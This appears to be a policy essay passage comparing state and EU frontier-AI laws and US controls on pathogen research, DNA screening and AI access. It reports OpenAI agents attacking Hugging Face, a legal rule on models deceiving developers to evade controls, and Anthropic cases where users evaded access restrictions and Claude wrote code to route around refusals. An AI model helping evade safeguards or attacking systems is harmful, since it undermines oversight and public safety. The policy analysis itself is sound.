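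Legislators can reasonably exclude fraud from a law on catastrophic risk, even when total losses are large. Criminals use telephones to commit billions of dollars' worth of fraud, but few people would want every phone company to prepare a catastrophic-risk assessment because of it. However, an AI developer may be the only organisation that can see thousands of accounts running the same fraud. Requiring developers to report large patterns of misuse would make use of that knowledge without classifying each fraud as a catastrophe.

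### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a narrower test for harm. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition and exclusions almost word for word, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

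New York can resolve the ambiguity more easily because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act. The office could explain in a rule when an assembled answer is in "substantially similar form". Such a rule would not bind California, but developers would probably take note of it because they sell the same models in both states.

The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. A developer could therefore blame the choices of the user who carried out an attack, but the clause doesn't specify how much weight that argument should have.

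Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition and exclusions, so the six-week case is equally uncertain under it. Its main innovation is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor must have relevant expertise, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.

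The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, and doesn't have to decide independently whether a model is too dangerous to release. But the auditor can see unredacted documents, so it may discover that a company has interpreted the public-information exclusion very broadly. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the final law omitted them. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, predicted in February 2026 that the audits could return under the next governor.

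### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk", which it defines as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure.

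A million small frauds could in principle qualify, because a model's reach can matter as much as the harm from any one event. But if a much weaker model can write equally convincing letters, a company could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models.

The EU also has no general exclusion for publicly accessible information. A recital to the AI Act lists lower "barriers to entry" for developing weapons as an example of a possible systemic risk. Six weeks of research is such a barrier, so the hour-long answer fits the European wording more easily than California's. It is still unclear whether removing that barrier makes a significant difference.

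The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Companies that sign it must always consider four risks and look for others. The four are weapons that can cause mass casualties, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For weapons and cyberattacks, the Code covers help that significantly lowers barriers to entry or significantly increases the impact attackers can achieve. It also mentions help with scaling up cyberattacks, which directly includes acceleration.

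The Code lets a company do less testing if its new model is about as safe as a "safe reference model", or safer. The company must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison. The Code assumes it does if it developed the reference model itself. The new model must also score no higher on relevant tests and have no known difference that would increase the risk.

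This is much stricter than excusing a model because a rival has released something equally dangerous. A company usually can't inspect a rival's private model closely enough to use it as a reference, and it can't use any model as a reference if it has reason to think that model's risk is unacceptable. The Code is more permissive about protecting models from theft, because its security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download.

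### What crossing the line triggers

| Law | Harm or risk covered | Independent checks | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss, from one listed incident | No required audit | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | No required audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
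| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Annual audit from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Significant impact that can spread at scale | The Code usually requires outside evaluators | Without undue delay | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the three states, most duties apply once the model and the company's revenue are large enough, even if no one has found a catastrophic risk. A large developer must publish a framework, and it must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

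If an assessment finds a catastrophic risk, the required mitigation depends largely on the developer's own framework. None of the three state laws directly prohibits releasing a model that poses such a risk. They penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. Suppose one company promises to withhold a model that doubles novices' success in a laboratory trial, and another promises to withhold one that provides "significant" help. If both release a model that doubles success, the attorney general would have a much easier case against the first company.

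The fines are also small. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. New York originally set maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million. These laws don't let victims sue for breaches of the safety rules, so they must rely on ordinary claims such as negligence.

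Some dangerous events don't meet the statutory definition of harm. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, their conduct resembled the autonomous cyberattacks that SB 53 lists, but TheWrap reported that the attack did no serious damage. The developer might still have to report such an event under a separate rule for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That rule applies only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

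EU law requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers, and it can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

### Federal proposals

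Congress appears not to have passed a comparable law by late 2026. President Donald Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 discouraging state regulation of AI, but SB 53 still took effect the following month. Wiener has proposed SB 53 as a national standard.

Two federal bills would take other approaches. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit developing or deploying AI smarter than humans. The ban would depend on a system's capabilities, regardless of its contribution to a particular harm. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and California's attorney general has expressed support for the idea of a kill switch.

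The state laws allow for a possible federal standard. California and New York can let developers follow federal rules on incident reporting if those rules are at least substantially equivalent to their own. Illinois would also require the federal rules to include independent audits.

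## Restricted pathogen research done with AI help

SB 53 and similar laws regulate companies that develop AI models. Scientists who work with dangerous viruses and toxins follow other rules, which depend on what they work with, what an experiment might produce and who pays for it. None of these rules depends on how fast the work goes, so they are a good test of whether regulating an act is enough when a tool speeds it up.

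Suppose a virologist wants to study how a virus adapts to a new host. Reading the literature, planning the experiments and writing a grant application would take her six months on her own, but an AI system cuts this to two weeks. She would propose the same experiments either way.

### Rules on agents, outcomes and money

This is dual-use research, meaning its results could help someone make either a vaccine or a weapon. The United States oversees such work in several overlapping ways. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates anyone who possesses listed pathogens and toxins, whoever pays for the research. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, attaches safety rules to its grants. According to NIH (2026), these rules currently cover institutions it supports that work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A draft that was open for comment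 until 19 October would extend them to other hazards, including natural pathogens that cause human disease.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, governs federal funding. It is based on research outcomes, whereas the policies it replaced relied on lists of agents. Research counts as "dangerous gain-of-function" if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The government will not fund such research. It may fund other work that could have one of these outcomes, but only after an independent board reviews it.

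The policy binds researchers who receive or apply for federal money, institutions that receive it, and the agencies that provide it. Those that break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years. The policy only encourages laboratories without federal money to follow similar procedures, and it states that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance, and NIH does not appear to have published any as of early December. Until the guidance and the review system are in place, a suspension ordered in 2025 still applies to federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work.

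The policy exempts most purely computational research. Scientists may use software to design new biological agents unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern to the government. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. The virologist's AI system could therefore help with the whole design without triggering a review, but her plan to test the design in a laboratory would trigger one if the work might lead to a listed outcome.

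Speed can still change an experiment's classification indirectly. A project has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, but not if they would consider it possible and highly unlikely. Suppose each microbe variant a laboratory tests has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of turning out dangerous. A project that tests 10 variants has a 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous one. If AI lets the laboratory test 500 with the same grant, the chance rises to 39 percent, which is too high for experts to call highly unlikely.

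### Five cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The American rules do not cover this research, and the scientists had evaded Anthropic's restrictions on access from certain countries.

In one case, Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American AI models. Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator was back within days. The operator then had Claude write much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, describing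 the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because of the filters on Anthropic's better models, the researcher could use only its weakest ones. Anthropic judged that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis, ideas and study design.

The clearest example of AI speeding up this research was a grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft the whole application for a reseller's customer, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The filter allowed this because the project focused on weakening a virus.

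The remaining two scientists studied or redesigned toxins, mostly for medical purposes such as new painkillers. One told Claude to describe the molecules vaguely in progress reports for a national research programme. The filters allowed most of this work too, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, which is the danger its CB-1 threshold covers.

Anthropic did not know what the scientists intended and does not assert that they meant harm. Some users reached Claude through a service that kept no record of their conversations. The scientists themselves may not have known what their work was for. Anthropic mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

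Anthropic closed the accounts it found, used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shared its findings on the chikungunya case with governments and other AI companies. American law does not appear to have required any of this. The July policy places no duty on companies whose software scientists use, and nothing suggests that these scientists had American funding. State AI laws require developers to report serious incidents, but drafting a grant application is probably not one. Export controls could have applied if Anthropic had known that its help was going to a weapons programme, but it had no such knowledge.

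### Reasons for doubt

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account because it withheld the names of the countries and institutions. This protects working scientists who may have done nothing wrong, but readers must rely on the company's judgement. Anthropic also has an interest in concluding that advanced biological help is safe only in programmes for trusted users, since it sells access to its models and loses control of them to unauthorised resellers. However, it disclosed that a banned operator had quickly returned and that Claude had written code for evading refusals, which a company that only wanted good publicity would probably have left out.

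Hiding one's location is weak evidence of a dangerous purpose. A scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve may only want a better tool than she can otherwise get. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases also don't show that Claude brought any dangerous result closer. The users were working scientists, and the orthopoxvirus application described access to a high-containment laboratory. Drafting an application in an hour may save weeks of desk work, but it doesn't change how long infected animals take to fall ill. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that researchers linked to certain states want its models and routinely evade its controls, not as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

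The cases are more useful for showing which researchers the rules don't cover. The July policy would have required an American university to assess the chikungunya project before applying for federal money, whether a person or an AI system wrote the application. The project was outside American oversight because of its location and funding, and it would have been even without Claude.

### Controlling the research

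Governments can try to control the research itself, the materials it needs, or access to the AI system. An advantage of controlling research is that it directly addresses whether an experiment should happen. These controls work well for scientists who depend on grants and whose colleagues know about their work. They miss foreign laboratories without American funding, most privately funded work, and anyone working in secret.

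They also burden lawful science. An institution that proposes potentially dangerous work must set up a review group of at least five experts, and all institutions with federal life sciences funding must train their researchers every year. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concerns that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support.

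Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose in Nature that dual-use research policies should account for new risks from technologies such as AI, while recognising the benefits of genetically modifying viruses (Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* quotes their summary). The July policy partly does this by creating a government group to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap. But the policy itself must be reviewed only every four years, which is a long time in AI development. A modest further step would be to ask applicants whether an AI system designed the organism they plan to make, since reviewers may have less experience with such designs.

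### Controlling the DNA

Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialised companies, and some make their own with a benchtop machine. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private organisations began working on ways to prevent misuse after researchers chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002. Suppliers later screened orders voluntarily.

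On 5 November 2026 the US government made it a condition of its research funding that recipients buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers' identities and check orders for dangerous sequences. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* gives NIH's deadlines as 13 July 2027 for the DNA and 11 October 2027 for the machines.

Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified support in a *Science* report, which 王 (2026) relayed in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether the agency responsible for standards would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objected that the policy exempts very short sequences and researchers without federal funds. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it applies only in the United States and does not cover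 benchtop machines already in use or other ways of modifying DNA.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could cover the other buyers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market.

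Screening DNA orders burdens lawful science mostly through delay and expense. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally requires a company to turn a customer away. He wants a law that binds all suppliers, because a supplier that skips the checks can take business from those that do them.

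AI makes DNA orders harder to screen. Most screening systems compare an order with known pathogens and toxins, so they are less reliable for AI-designed sequences that resemble nothing in nature. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explained that on 13 October a federal standard was due to switch to judging sequences by what they do. The promised guidance for suppliers had not appeared by 2 October.

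People who think materials and laboratory skill are the real limit on biological attacks have good reason to prefer this kind of control. On their view, a faster plan achieves little if the planner cannot get the materials or do the work. The laboratory trial near Boston, where AI gave novices no clear advantage, offers some support for this view. But bad advice from the models was part of the reason, so better models may make laboratory skill less of a limit. The argument is about novices, though. The scientists in Anthropic's cases already had training, so AI help mostly saves them time.

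### Controlling access to AI

An AI company can refuse dangerous requests, check who its users are, or reserve its most advanced biological help for people it has vetted. These controls can take effect before anyone orders materials, and they cover foreign and privately funded scientists whom American research policy does not. They do not cover people who use another company's model or a downloaded one. In Anthropic's cases, one researcher turned to weaker models after being refused, and other users who were refused went to a competitor.

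Refusals can hinder lawful science because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 biology questions, 10 of them dangerous. A filter that stops every dangerous question and wrongly stops 2 percent of the others would block about 2,000 harmless questions to catch those 10. Anthropic concedes that a filter cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical work, which is its main argument for vetting users instead.

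Vetting would let a known vaccine laboratory ask questions that the filter blocks for everyone else. It would also hinder resellers, which hide many customers behind one account. But a student at a small college may find it harder to qualify than a professor at a famous university, and storing conversations to detect misuse exposes unpublished ideas. Vetting can also confirm that someone is a virologist, but it can't show what her employer plans to do with the results.

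Governments could check the models as well as the users. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) describe the current American system as voluntary consultation between AI companies and federal officials. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that the most powerful models are reviewed for serious national security risks.

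A rule that covers everyone is best applied to DNA orders, because suppliers can check them regardless of which AI model the customer used or what the customer intended. Controls on AI access are more useful for detecting a worrying project early. Neither can replace a review of the experiment, since a legitimate laboratory with approved materials can still propose one that is too dangerous to do.

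### When the work outpaces the review

Cutting the virologist's planning time from six months to two weeks does not change the class of the experiment, but it does affect its reviewers. The independent board should normally make its recommendation within 90 days. Suppose it can review 100 proposals a year and receives 80. If AI lets scientists write twice as many, the board will receive 160, and 60 will still be waiting at the end of the year. A proposal submitted then would wait more than seven months before the board reached it. The board could clear the queue by spending less time on each proposal, but it would be more likely to miss a dangerous one.

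Faster projects also leave less time to detect and stop misuse. Suppose colleagues or officials usually need three months to notice that a project has become dangerous. If the rest of the work takes two years, they have 21 months to stop it, but if it takes four months, they have one. AI can't make cells grow faster, so few laboratory projects will speed up that much. Computational projects could, and the July policy mostly exempts those.

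The policy requires institutions to check approved projects at least once a year. A project that would have had four annual checks might have only one if AI helped the team finish in a year. Institutions could instead schedule checks by stage, for example before a team first makes a new variant and again before it tests the variant in animals, so that a fast project gets as many checks as a slow one. The policy also says that if research may have become dangerous gain-of-function, the lead scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. This duty works at any project speed, but it depends on the scientist recognising the danger and being honest about it.
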